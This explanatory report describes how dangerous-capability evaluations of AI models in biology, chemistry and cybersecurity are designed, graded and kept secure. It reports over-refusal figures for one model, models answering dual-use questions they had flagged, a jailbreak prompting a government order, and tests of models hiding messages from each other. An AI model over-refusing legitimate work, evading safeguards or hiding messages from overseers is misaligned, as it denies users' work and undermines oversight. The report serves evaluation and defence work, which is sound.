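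They do much less to justify the June order. It applied to a French virologist as well as a Russian intelligence officer, but not to an American criminal. The supposed danger was a jailbreak that people of any nationality could use. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so the order also cut off American security professionals who were using the models for defence, as Gizmodo pointed out.

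Someone's status as a foreign person can also change for reasons that have little to do with trustworthiness. The French virologist would stop being a foreign person on the day she received a green card, though her knowledge, relatives and loyalties would be the same. The ITAR have the opposite flaw, because they count a citizenship even if the person gave it up as a child.

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme is a more careful compromise. Many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects must pass an individual check before they start work, but nationals of the EU, the United States and several other allies are exempt. Officials can still approve a trustworthy scientist from a non-exempt country. American developers could do something similar by opening general laboratory questions to all qualified experts and checking individuals before they see unpublished weapons-related detail.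 They would lose fewer virologists this way, though they would still need a licence wherever the law requires one.

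## How is dangerous knowledge handled while experts work with it?

Assessing a dangerous ability can itself create an information hazard. The questions in a test about weapons could show an attacker where people usually get stuck, the marking guide could explain how to get past those points, and a list of the questions most candidates fail could show what published sources leave out. The organisations that write such tests therefore limit what they write down, who sees it and what they publish.

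In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested whether 52 models refuse dangerous biological requests, and found one high-risk theme on which most of the models answered every prompt. The researchers, nearly all of them at SecureBio, call the theme "CA-1" and don't say what it covers, because naming it would show attackers what to ask about. A developer that wants its model to refuse these prompts has to contact SecureBio.

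### Grading, stand-ins and splitting

Organisations usually begin by grading material by sensitivity. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts biological and chemical tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities, and private tests of work that leads directly to a harmful agent or to a stand-in for one. BioTIER grades subject matter instead, and attaches a rule about access to each grade:

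| Grade | Prompts | Who should get an answer from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Almost nobody; developers should also remove it from training data |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues accept that the grading is still partly subjective.

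Harmless stand-ins keep dangerous material out of the test altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who study AI help with real weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. They often measure help with a similar but harmless procedure instead, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. However, a stand-in may lack whatever makes the real agent difficult. Choosing a good one requires knowing the real procedure, so the person who designs the test still needs dangerous knowledge, though participants and readers are not exposed to it.

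Another precaution is to split a pathway so that each expert works on one step and few people see the whole. Published examples of this are much harder to find, and SecureBio's published working rules do not mention it. Some benchmarks do divide the subject matter. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents three tasks, each matching one step on a possible route to harm. It leaves out other steps, but apparently not as a precaution, since the researchers suggest that later work could add them.

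Liu and colleagues argue that tests are particularly informative when their tasks together cover a whole route, because assessors can then estimate whether a model could complete it. The most useful set of tests is therefore also the most dangerous to keep in one place. An organisation could have separate experts write the steps and let one or two trusted colleagues assemble them, but an expert who sees only her own step can't notice that it doesn't fit the next one.

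### Transcripts, secure systems and held-out questions

If a red-teaming session succeeds, the transcript of the tester's questions and the model's answers may contain information that the developer's safeguards should have withheld. Outside evaluators still have good reason to read transcripts, which can reveal faulty methods or misleading results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers remove sensitive passages not essential to the result, send the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security, and use non-disclosure agreements.

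When the US nuclear weapons agency tested Claude, it worked inside a secure environment and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without the secrets behind them. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised for a researcher on biological and chemical risks and accepted only "US persons" as export rules define them, Cyber Daily reported. SecureBio reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate.

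SecureBio also withholds some questions from everyone outside the organisation. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the withheld ones, the shared questions have probably leaked into its training data. SecureBio also adds "canary strings" to its tests, which are distinctive sequences of characters that make a leaked file easy to find. When it runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the answers and reports only overall scores so that the developer can't train the model to pass particular questions. These precautions mainly protect the test's accuracy, but keeping the answers within one organisation also protects the most hazardous information in the test.

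### Who decides what to leave out of a report?

Findings are sometimes too dangerous to publish, but a company can also use this as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. The rules of SecureBio, a nonprofit, are meant to separate the two cases. SecureBio shows its report to the developer before publication, and the developer can point out confidential business information but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio itself removes hazardous details, relying on BioTIER's list of dangerous subjects, on advice from academics, civil society and governments, or on both. It then states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

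Developers have a looser scheme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts findings from biological tests by whether they should be public, shared with trusted networks of experts, or kept private. It covers "attention hazards" as well as information hazards. Someone creates an attention hazard by pointing out a danger that others had overlooked, even without explaining how to bring it about. The decision to hide the name of theme CA-1 makes sense for this reason.

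*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more formal procedure for such decisions. A committee would record who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, how much to disclose, and when to review the decision. The members would sign the record, and the publication would name them. Anyone affected could contest the restriction, the committee's independence, or a failure to lift the restriction on time. At least half of those hearing the appeal would have to be new to the case. Signing would probably make members more careful. It might also make some reluctant to release anything, because the public would blame them by name for a harmful disclosure but seldom notice an unnecessary restriction.

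Too much restriction makes evaluation results hard for outsiders to interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that outsiders can usually interpret a question-and-answer benchmark because they can look at sample questions. For other kinds of evaluation, developers disclose too little for a reader to know what a given performance means.

### What three benchmark teams released

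*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published a large set of questions on weapons-related knowledge. The virologists behind the Virology Capabilities Test, described in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, kept their questions private. The BioTIER team took an approach between the two.

| Benchmark | What the team published | What it kept back | What others can obtain |
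|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security (first version) | Every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, including 122 in biology | The public set, without applying |
| Virology Capabilities Test | A description of the test, and scores for models and virologists | The question set; the most hazardous virology never went into it | Results, when SecureBio tests a model |
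| BioTIER | Its risk grades, methods and the models' scores | The full set of 542 prompts, a held-out set and the name of one theme | The benchmark, on request, for legitimate testing of models |

WMDP had to be public because Li and colleagues wanted researchers everywhere to practise "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model after training, and those researchers need a common test of whether it worked. The team therefore wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They excluded a question if even one expert objected. In biology and chemistry, two further experts judged whether each question was sensitive, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export controls.

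The team used the 122 rejected biology questions to check whether the milder public ones were a good substitute. Two open models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but the models were small even for 2024, and a stronger model might do well on one set and badly on the other. Li and colleagues also caution that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine separate facts into a working plan.

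The Virology Capabilities Test was harder to publish safely than WMDP. Much of what WMDP covers is already on the internet, so publishing a question about it gives an attacker little. The virology team removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The test's 68 contributors drew on their own laboratory experience, and publishing their answers would have put practical knowledge online that was previously hard to find there. Anyone who tests tacit knowledge faces this trade-off, because questions that measure it well also have answers that reveal more of it.

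BioTIER's prompts are requests without answers, so there is no answer key to steal. Publishing the prompts would still give attackers ideas, and would let a developer train its model to refuse those 542 prompts while still answering similar ones. Sharing them on request reduces both risks. Marshall and colleagues also keep a held-out set, because they expect that some developers may train on the benchmark anyway.

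### Managed access and the 2025 *Science* paper

Under managed access, only vetted applicants receive sensitive data. The best-documented case began in late 2023, when researchers at Microsoft used AI tools to redesign known toxins on a computer. Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, but the screening software missed some of the redesigned versions. Publishing the research in full would have helped anyone trying to get past the screening.

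Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team borrowed a practice from computer security, where researchers keep a newly discovered flaw secret until a fix is in use. The team worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations, which improved the software. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the fix. The team had asked government agencies and biosecurity experts what it should publish. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint.

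The compromise was to publish the paper and place the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, a nonprofit whose full name is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. It works as follows:

1. A researcher tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she wants the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
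3. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
4. She signs an agreement suited to her request, including a promise of confidentiality, before she receives anything.

IBBIS can release material to everyone once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. These provisions matter because a scientist may want to check the result in ten years, when the original team has moved on and can't be reached.

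Managed access lets sceptical scientists repeat the work, which they cannot do with a developer's private evaluation. Its main weakness is that nobody can recall a file after sending it. A confidentiality agreement deters a scientist with a career to lose, but it would not stop a thief who broke into her computer. The *Science* case was also unusually favourable because a fix existed before publication. A team that finds a dangerous ability in a publicly downloadable model has no equivalent fix to wait for.

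Vetting also raises a question of fairness, because a committee can check a scientist at a famous university more easily than one at a small institute abroad. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends stricter access for riskier tools but says that developers should balance security against equitable access. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says that legitimate researchers should have hazardous biological data, but that nobody should post them where "no one can track who downloads" them. She adds that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk, so some have to guess.

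### The objection to hiring weapons experts

In March 2026, the BBC reported on Anthropic's and OpenAI's advertisements for experts on weapons and biological risks. Semafor picked up the story on 17 March and wrote that Anthropic's recruit would help train Claude. Anthropic's advertisement offered a chance to "shape how AI systems handle sensitive chemical and explosives information". A worried reader could take this to mean that Anthropic would feed such information to its model.

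The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, reports the objection that efforts to stop a model from giving out weapons information may expose it to more of that information during training and testing, even if the developer instructs it not to use what it learns. Researchers also questioned whether it was safe to entrust such data to AI systems when no international treaty governs the practice. Anthropic answered that the role was in line with others it had created for sensitive subjects. In July a spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly hires people who understand these harms to test its systems and strengthen its defences before a model's release.

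Having experts test a model poses less risk of exposing it to dangerous knowledge than it may seem. Asking a model questions does not change its weights, so it learns nothing lasting unless the developer later trains it on the transcripts. Developers can also teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests paired with refusals, without including any dangerous answers. Models also contained much of the relevant knowledge long before these advertisements appeared. According to SecureBio, a model released in February 2024 already outscored the typical virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. Refusing to hire experts would leave that knowledge in the models and give developers fewer people who could recognise it.

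Some risk remains because a team of weapons experts produces new threat models, marking guides and transcripts, which a spy or a careless employee could leak. In its reply, Anthropic explains why it wants the experts but not how it protects what they write.

The reply also doesn't address oversight. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, compares the new recruits to the inspectors who verify arms-control treaties. Those inspectors answer to governments, whereas a company's expert answers to its management, which can overrule or dismiss her. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and deep expertise, but it cannot require an AI company to share any test results. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* similarly complains that the firms building the most dangerous capabilities also decide how to contain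 them.

To support this argument, Sofi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic argued that a company cannot sensibly bind itself while its competitors race ahead. A company can evidently withdraw a voluntary rule when competition makes the rule a disadvantage. Sofi wants the law to require all developers to submit their weapons-related evaluations to an expert outside body, and wants formal links between developers and institutions such as the OPCW.

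This is the stronger of the two objections. Government institutes and nonprofits do test some models, and six large companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors, but much of that checking depends on the companies' consent. However, Sofi's remedy would increase the risk of leaks by sending the evaluations to more bodies, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate like the OPCW's to receive the biological ones. A small office of cleared specialists with a legal right to read the results would meet most of the objection at less risk than wide circulation.

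### Testers whose prompts look like misuse

A virologist who tests whether a model gives dangerous help has to ask for dangerous help. The developer's filters check only her words, which may be the same as an attacker's. Models can also refuse harmless questions that are close to dangerous ones. In BioTIER, the most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4 per cent of the dangerous prompts, but it also refused almost a quarter of the prompts it should have answered.

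A contractor such as SecureBio avoids this problem because the developer has agreed to the test and may supply a version without filters. A tester without an agreement could lose her account for breaking the developer's terms of use. She also has to consider the weapons and export laws, because good intentions may not be a complete defence if she obtains or passes on controlled information.

Trusted-access schemes solve part of this. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations describe themselves and their planned work, and those that pass vetting can use OpenAI's main models for legitimate biology. Organisations that need its most capable biological models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. This should help a laboratory whose ordinary work sets off the filters. It is less suitable for independent testers, because they may not belong to an organisation and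 their purpose is to find out what harm the model could do.

BioTIER proposes letting biosecurity researchers, after more thorough vetting, ask a model about even the most dangerous subjects to check what it can still do once the developer has tried to remove the knowledge. It also notes that people may share passwords or fake an affiliation, that institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff, and that a developer can verify someone's identity far more easily than their intentions. A developer can at least watch how a trusted user behaves and withdraw their access, which IBBIS cannot do with a file it has already sent.

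No such scheme removes all the legal risk to testers, because a company can promise not to suspend or sue a tester but cannot exempt her from criminal law or export controls. Only governments could do that, for example through a legal "safe harbour" for people who register a test in advance, keep the results confidential and report them promptly to the developer. Without that protection, independent experts have good reason to avoid the questions that most need testing, or to work only under contract to the companies whose models they are assessing.

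## How is a scientist's knowledge turned into an automated test?

An automated test is based on something a scientist knows from experience and produces a score that a computer can calculate for every new model. One example starts with the student who killed his yeast by stirring it into hot agar. Turning his mistake into a test takes a scientist, an engineer and several rounds of checking, and some of the scientist's knowledge is lost in the process.

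### Writing the question

The engineer starts by interviewing the scientist, here a technician who has poured hundreds of dishes, about a time when the experiment failed. The engineer asks what she noticed first, what she suspected and what would have changed her mind. Asking about a particular failure usually works better than asking what matters most, because people remember events more easily than they can list their habits. Even so, the technician may not mention that she always holds the flask for a moment before adding the yeast, because she no longer notices that she does it.

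The technician and the engineer then look for the limiting step, where most people fail. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, recommends that a dangerous-capability test identify the bottleneck that a model removes or weakens. The technician knows that beginners can weigh powder and pour dishes but often misjudge the temperature. The engineer tries the problem on existing models, because a question they all answer correctly can't be used to tell which is better. Teams can lose the link to the threat model here by choosing a step that is easy to write about instead of one that would stop an attacker.

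The technician writes a question and a correct answer, and the engineer removes accidental clues. Their first draft reads: "A student stirred baker's yeast into melted agar and poured the dishes at once. Nothing grew in two days. What most likely went wrong, and what should the student do next time?" The draft already leaves out the smell, the look of the dishes and everything else the technician would have noticed at the bench.

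Other technicians attempt the draft without seeing the answer. One replies that the yeast may already have been dead, which the draft doesn't rule out. The author therefore adds that yeast from the same packet grew well when the student spread it on a cooled dish from the same batch of agar. That excludes dead yeast and poor nutrients and leaves heat as the best explanation. The new version is fairer but easier than the real problem. In a laboratory, the student would have to think of that comparison himself, and knowing which check to run is a large part of a technician's skill. The engineer records each attempt and sets aside any question on which the experts still disagree.

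### Marking the answers

A rubric lists what earns or loses points. The technician might give two points for blaming the hot agar, one for a way to check the temperature before adding yeast, and one for suggesting how to confirm the explanation. She might subtract two for advice that would ruin the next attempt, such as reheating the flask with the yeast inside, and set the pass mark at three. The engineer tries the rubric on answers that are hard to grade, such as a list of 15 possible causes that includes the right one. Without a rule against such lists, a model could pass by listing every possibility. Rubrics also tend to lose the expert's sense of priority, because points for separate facts do not show whether an answer put the most likely cause first.

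Gupta and colleagues used a more elaborate rubric for simulated attack plans. Technical experts rated each stage of a plan for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales, then estimated the probability that the stage would succeed. They also estimated the whole plan's chance of success, without knowing whether its author had used a model. Rating accuracy and completeness separately is useful because a plan can be accurate in everything it mentions and still fail because of what it omits.

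An automated grader is often another language model that receives the question, the rubric and an answer, and returns a mark. The engineer writes its instructions or trains it on answers that scientists have marked, and the scientists explain the borderline cases. Such a grader may miss a mistake that the rubric's author did not anticipate, even if a technician would probably notice it. Cruder graders miss more mistakes. For example, Gupta and colleagues used a keyword method to identify responses that gave technical instructions, but this method cannot check whether the instructions are correct.

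Multiple-choice questions need no such grader. The technician could write several statements about the failed dishes, some true and some false, and a computer could compare the model's choices with an answer key. The drawback is that a model may select a correct statement it would never have generated on its own.

### What if the experts disagree?

Before checking an automated grader against experts, a team needs to know how well the experts agree with each other. Suppose two virologists mark the same 100 answers to troubleshooting questions:

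| | Virologist B passes | Virologist B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist A passes | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Virologist A fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen by luck. Each virologist passes 60 per cent of the answers. If they handed out marks at random at that rate, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both fail it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved:

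kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The estimate is based on only 100 answers, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.42 to 0.75.

Kappa helps identify graders that look good only because most answers deserve the same mark. A grader that passed every answer would agree with each virologist 60 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be zero. Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If the virologists both passed 5, both failed 75 and each passed 10 that the other failed, they would still agree on 80 per cent, but chance agreement would rise to 0.745 and kappa would fall to about 0.22. Kappa can therefore be low in risk assessment, where seriously dangerous answers may be rare, even when graders agree on most answers.

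Suppose an engineer trains an automated grader on the marks in the table. Any mark it gives on the 20 disputed answers will contradict one of the virologists, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 90 per cent, even if it matches both on the other 80 answers. If the engineer uses only A's marks, the grader can at best copy A, and it will agree with B no better than A does, with a kappa of 0.58. A grader that reaches 0.58 against a new virologist is therefore doing about as well as a human colleague would.

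The virologists have to discuss the 20 disputed answers, because collecting more marks of the same kind will not settle the disagreements. If the rubric was vague, they can rewrite it and mark again. If the science is uncertain, they should drop the question or accept more than one answer. A third expert could break the ties and give the engineer tidy data, but this would hide the uncertainty from anyone who later reads the scores.

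Agreement among automated graders is less reassuring than agreement among people who judged independently. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested a panel of leading models as judges of how much harm an AI agent had done. The panel's ratings closely matched a scale computed from records of the agent's actions, but the models shared a blind spot for sequences of actions that become more harmful with each step, such as sending private content to an outsider and then deleting the record.

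### Setting a human baseline and running the model

A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts provided baselines for several biology tests. Experts who had not seen a question before had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it, and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. For the yeast question, the technician would find people who work with agar, and the engineer would time them and keep their answers separate from the answer key. The ban on consulting colleagues makes the test unlike ordinary lab work, where a puzzled technician would normally ask someone nearby.

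Differences in the time allowed can also distort comparisons. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had up to 90 minutes for each virology task, at least three times as long as the experts. A novice who outscored an expert might not have done so in half an hour.

The engineer then runs the model, usually several times and with the tools a scientist would have. These tools can greatly change the result. In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Luebbert, 2026), AI agents attempted 120 searches of public virus genome databases. Without a dedicated search tool, average accuracy ranged from 16.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 91.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. With the tool, every system reached at least 90 per cent. An assessor who had tested Claude Sonnet 4 only without the tool would have concluded that it could hardly do the job.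 The scientist should therefore read some of the failed attempts to see whether the model lacked biological knowledge or struggled with the software.

Test designers also have to decide how to score a model's refusals to answer. SecureBio excludes them from its knowledge scores, while Zhang and colleagues counted them as zero when they tested models on a long virology task. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, it scores 60 per cent under SecureBio's rule and 36 per cent if refusals count as zero. SecureBio's rule suits an assessor who wants to know what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards, while counting refusals as zero comes closer to measuring what an ordinary user would get.

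### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was built in much the same way. Its 68 contributors based the questions on problems they had encountered in the laboratory, and other experts reviewed the questions. The original version, from 2025, had 322 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the full test as having 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image. Some developers run only the questions without images, so their scores can't be compared with scores on the full test.

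Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and a model or person must pick out all the true ones and no others to score. This makes lucky guesses rare. It also helps explain why virologists score only about 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their specialities. If an expert has an 80 per cent chance of judging each of six statements correctly, and her mistakes are independent, she will get the whole question right only 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶).

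| Who answered | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet search | 5.1% | Up to 90 minutes per task, on a sample of 60 tasks |
| Virologists | About 22% | 15 to 30 minutes, in their own specialities |
| Leading model in the original study | 43.8% | Published in 2025 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | November 2026, refusals excluded, early version with its biological filters switched off |

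The novices' score suggests that the team removed the questions that people can answer with a search engine. The leading model in the original study outscored 94 per cent of the virologists, and models have improved a good deal since. According to SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top and about three percentage points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly three times as high as the virologists, but all-or-nothing marking makes the gap in ability look larger than it is. Under the same simplifying assumptions, with six statements per question, the virologists' score of 22 per cent corresponds to judging 78 per cent of single statements correctly, and the model's 61 per cent corresponds to 92 per cent. That is still a large gap, but the virologists were also working alone and with limited time.

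Models may also find the right statements through accidental clues in the wording. SecureBio's updated version of the test, VCT-v2, makes such shortcuts harder. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on that version too, so shortcuts probably explain little of its result. Compared with earlier models, it scored slightly higher on SecureBio's test about human pathogens but lower on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge.

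Tests can also become less informative as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. They found that many biology tasks were no longer useful for evaluating models, but a set of harder ones still was. Recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. This suggests that teams should keep asking experts for harder questions instead of retiring a whole test once average scores are high.

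### DualChem tests chemistry and judgement

DualChem is a chemistry test that the data company Scale AI published in October 2026. It came from a research agreement that Scale signed in February 2025 with the American testing centre, now called CAISSI. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and its experts advised on the test's scope and on how to classify the questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale keeps the questions private.

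*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions developed by chemists, most with advanced degrees. Reviewers with doctorates checked each question before it was included. The questions cover several kinds of laboratory chemistry, including the design, synthesis and purification of molecules. They are deliberately ambiguous, so that each could come from a graduate student or from someone planning harm. Many older safety tests used openly malicious requests, which are easier for a model to recognise and refuse.

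Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average. The best answered about 67 per cent correctly. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent on dual-use chemistry tasks without a model and about 48 per cent with one, so models can help someone who already has some training. It is unclear from these figures whether the best model is better than an expert, because Sehwag compares it with graduates, not with chemists who hold doctorates. A correct answer does not prove danger, since the questions have legitimate uses.

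DualChem also tests whether models can identify risky questions. Models often identified a question as dual-use and then answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. When Scale asked models to rate the severity of dual-use scenarios, their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' and varied widely from case to case. A developer that used such a model to sort red-team findings by severity could easily send its experts the wrong ones to review.

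Agreement was much higher in *SciHazard* (2026), where a committee of three leading models gave scientific questions the same severity label as experts 91.38 per cent of the time, and every miss was one level away. The most likely reason is the rubric, in which graders rated each question on two scales, one of them for the intent behind it, and a fixed table converted the two ratings into a severity level. For example, a question with a purely defensive purpose always received the lowest level. Models seem to follow experts' judgement better when experts have written it down as rules. But high agreement does not prove that the rules are right, because people and models applying the same faulty table will make the same mistakes. Unlike kappa, a percentage of matches also does not correct for matches that occur by chance.

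### Tests in which the model does the research

A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to carry out a project. Agent tasks test whether it can by giving it a computer, software and data, and leaving it to work through many steps. The scientist chooses a realistic problem and decides what counts as success. The engineer builds the environment and writes the program that checks the result. Because the program can often compare the output with known data, agent tasks avoid some of the disputes between graders.

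ABC-Bench, described by Liu and colleagues, is a set of three tasks that include writing code for simulated laboratory equipment such as liquid-handling robots. SecureBio also uses ReproBAIT, in which an agent reads published papers about a biological AI tool and must rebuild the tool by itself. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent across the tasks, where a score above 100 per cent means that it beat the published result. Rebuilding a tool normally takes someone with training in both biology and programming, so this is stronger evidence of practical ability than a set of correct answers, though it only covers work done on a computer.

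*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can invent a method for making predictions in computational biology, such as predictions of protein stability. A program measures how accurately the method predicts results that the model has not seen. OpenAI grades the method's novelty separately, which is difficult because two biologists may well disagree about whether an idea is new.

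### How OpenAI turns red-team findings into tests

Expert red-teaming finds problems that nobody thought to write a question about, but it is slow and expensive, so OpenAI tries to turn the findings into tests it can repeat on later models. Ahmad and colleagues write that after a round of red-teaming, staff decide which of the recorded examples break an existing policy. If no policy covers an example, staff have to write one or decide how the model should behave. The testers' prompts then become "seeds" for a larger set, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checks whether the model behaves as intended.

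OpenAI built an automated test for its image generator DALL-E 3 from prompts that testers had found to produce misleading, sexual or self-harm images. GPT-4 wrote many more prompts like these, and a GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused the bad ones or rewrote them acceptably. A finding can also lead to a new kind of test. After testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, OpenAI built evaluations of whether one model could hide a message and another could recover it.

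This method suits questions about behaviour better than questions about scientific ability. If a model rewrites a request for a violent picture in a hundred ways, almost anyone can check that the meaning hasn't changed. But a small change to the conditions in a virologist's troubleshooting question may make the original answer wrong, and only a virologist would notice. The team would need her to check the variations, which removes much of the saving. The tester's notes on why an answer was risky can also get lost if the engineer keeps only the prompt and a label. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is.

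### Why tacit knowledge is hard to test

The yeast question tests whether a model knows that agar has to cool, but not whether a beginner who reads the answer would recognise the right temperature by touch or finish pouring before the agar sets. An expert can write questions only about the parts of a skill that she is aware of and can put into words. Written tests therefore cover the practical knowledge that is easiest to express, which is also what a language model can most easily learn and pass on. A high score is much weaker evidence about the practical knowledge that the test leaves out. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, models gave novices no significant help even though they already did well on written biology tests.

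Test designers use several proxies for practical skill. One is to show the model what a scientist would see. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 tasks that involved interpreting scientific images, with three attempts at each. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64 per cent. The models solved similar numbers of tasks in at least one attempt, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Consistency matters to a beginner who cannot tell a good reading of an image from a bad one. The test supplied the images, so it did not measure whether models could decide what to photograph.

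Other proxies test a researcher's judgement about what to do next. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, according to Turner. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. It cannot have memorised the results, but 21 are too few to detect small differences between models, and each one uses up an unpublished finding. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a similar test for drug discovery in which models choose which compounds to test next.

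Simulated laboratories are the closest that automated tests come to real laboratory work. In an exercise that Turner also describes, the firm Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and carry out a simulated project to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms. The project would have taken weeks in a real laboratory, and the model had to operate instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes without further guidance. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which most attackers would not have, and a simulator can include only the kinds of failure that its designers thought of. OpenAI has not yet set a score on this test that would indicate a worrying level of help.

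OpenAI still relies directly on experts for some questions. It invited two leading specialists in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, would come up with new biological threats in response to simple, open-ended prompts. They worked in a secure environment and concluded that the model struggled to combine known ideas creatively. An automated version of this test would need an answer key, which nobody can write for ideas that do not exist yet.

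Even a good proxy does not show how much a model adds to the danger. Anterola and colleagues treat the expected harm from a type of attack as the number of attempts a year, multiplied by the probability of success and the harm per success. Test scores could in principle help estimate how far a model raises that probability. They worked through an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, but found the evidence in biology too limited to support a numerical threshold. Nobody can yet convert a rise from 22 to 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, into a change in the probability of a successful attack.

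## How does the work differ for cybersecurity experts?

A hacking test can include the attack itself, whereas a written biology test leaves out the laboratory work. The model can attack a real computer that the testers own, and a program can check whether the attack worked. Security experts therefore spend less time than biologists marking answers and more time building systems for models to attack.

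Cybersecurity tests usually check whether an attack succeeded by hiding a "flag", a secret string of characters that only a successful attacker could read. If a model outputs the flag, its attack almost certainly worked, and the examiner doesn't need to know how. Biologists have no equivalent check, so if a model explains how to rescue a failing cell culture, an expert has to judge whether the advice would work, or someone has to spend weeks trying it.

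### What security experts build and judge

| Test | What the model has to do | What the experts do |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Find a flag behind a weakness that someone planted | Write the puzzle and time people solving it |
| Exploit-development task | Turn a known flaw into a working attack (an "exploit") on a test copy of the software | Choose the flaws and define the stages of progress |
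| Cyber range | Work through a simulated network of many computers | Design the network and decide how well to defend it |
| Vulnerability-finding task | Find a flaw in real, current software or devices | Set the goal, estimate the difficulty and report new flaws to the makers |

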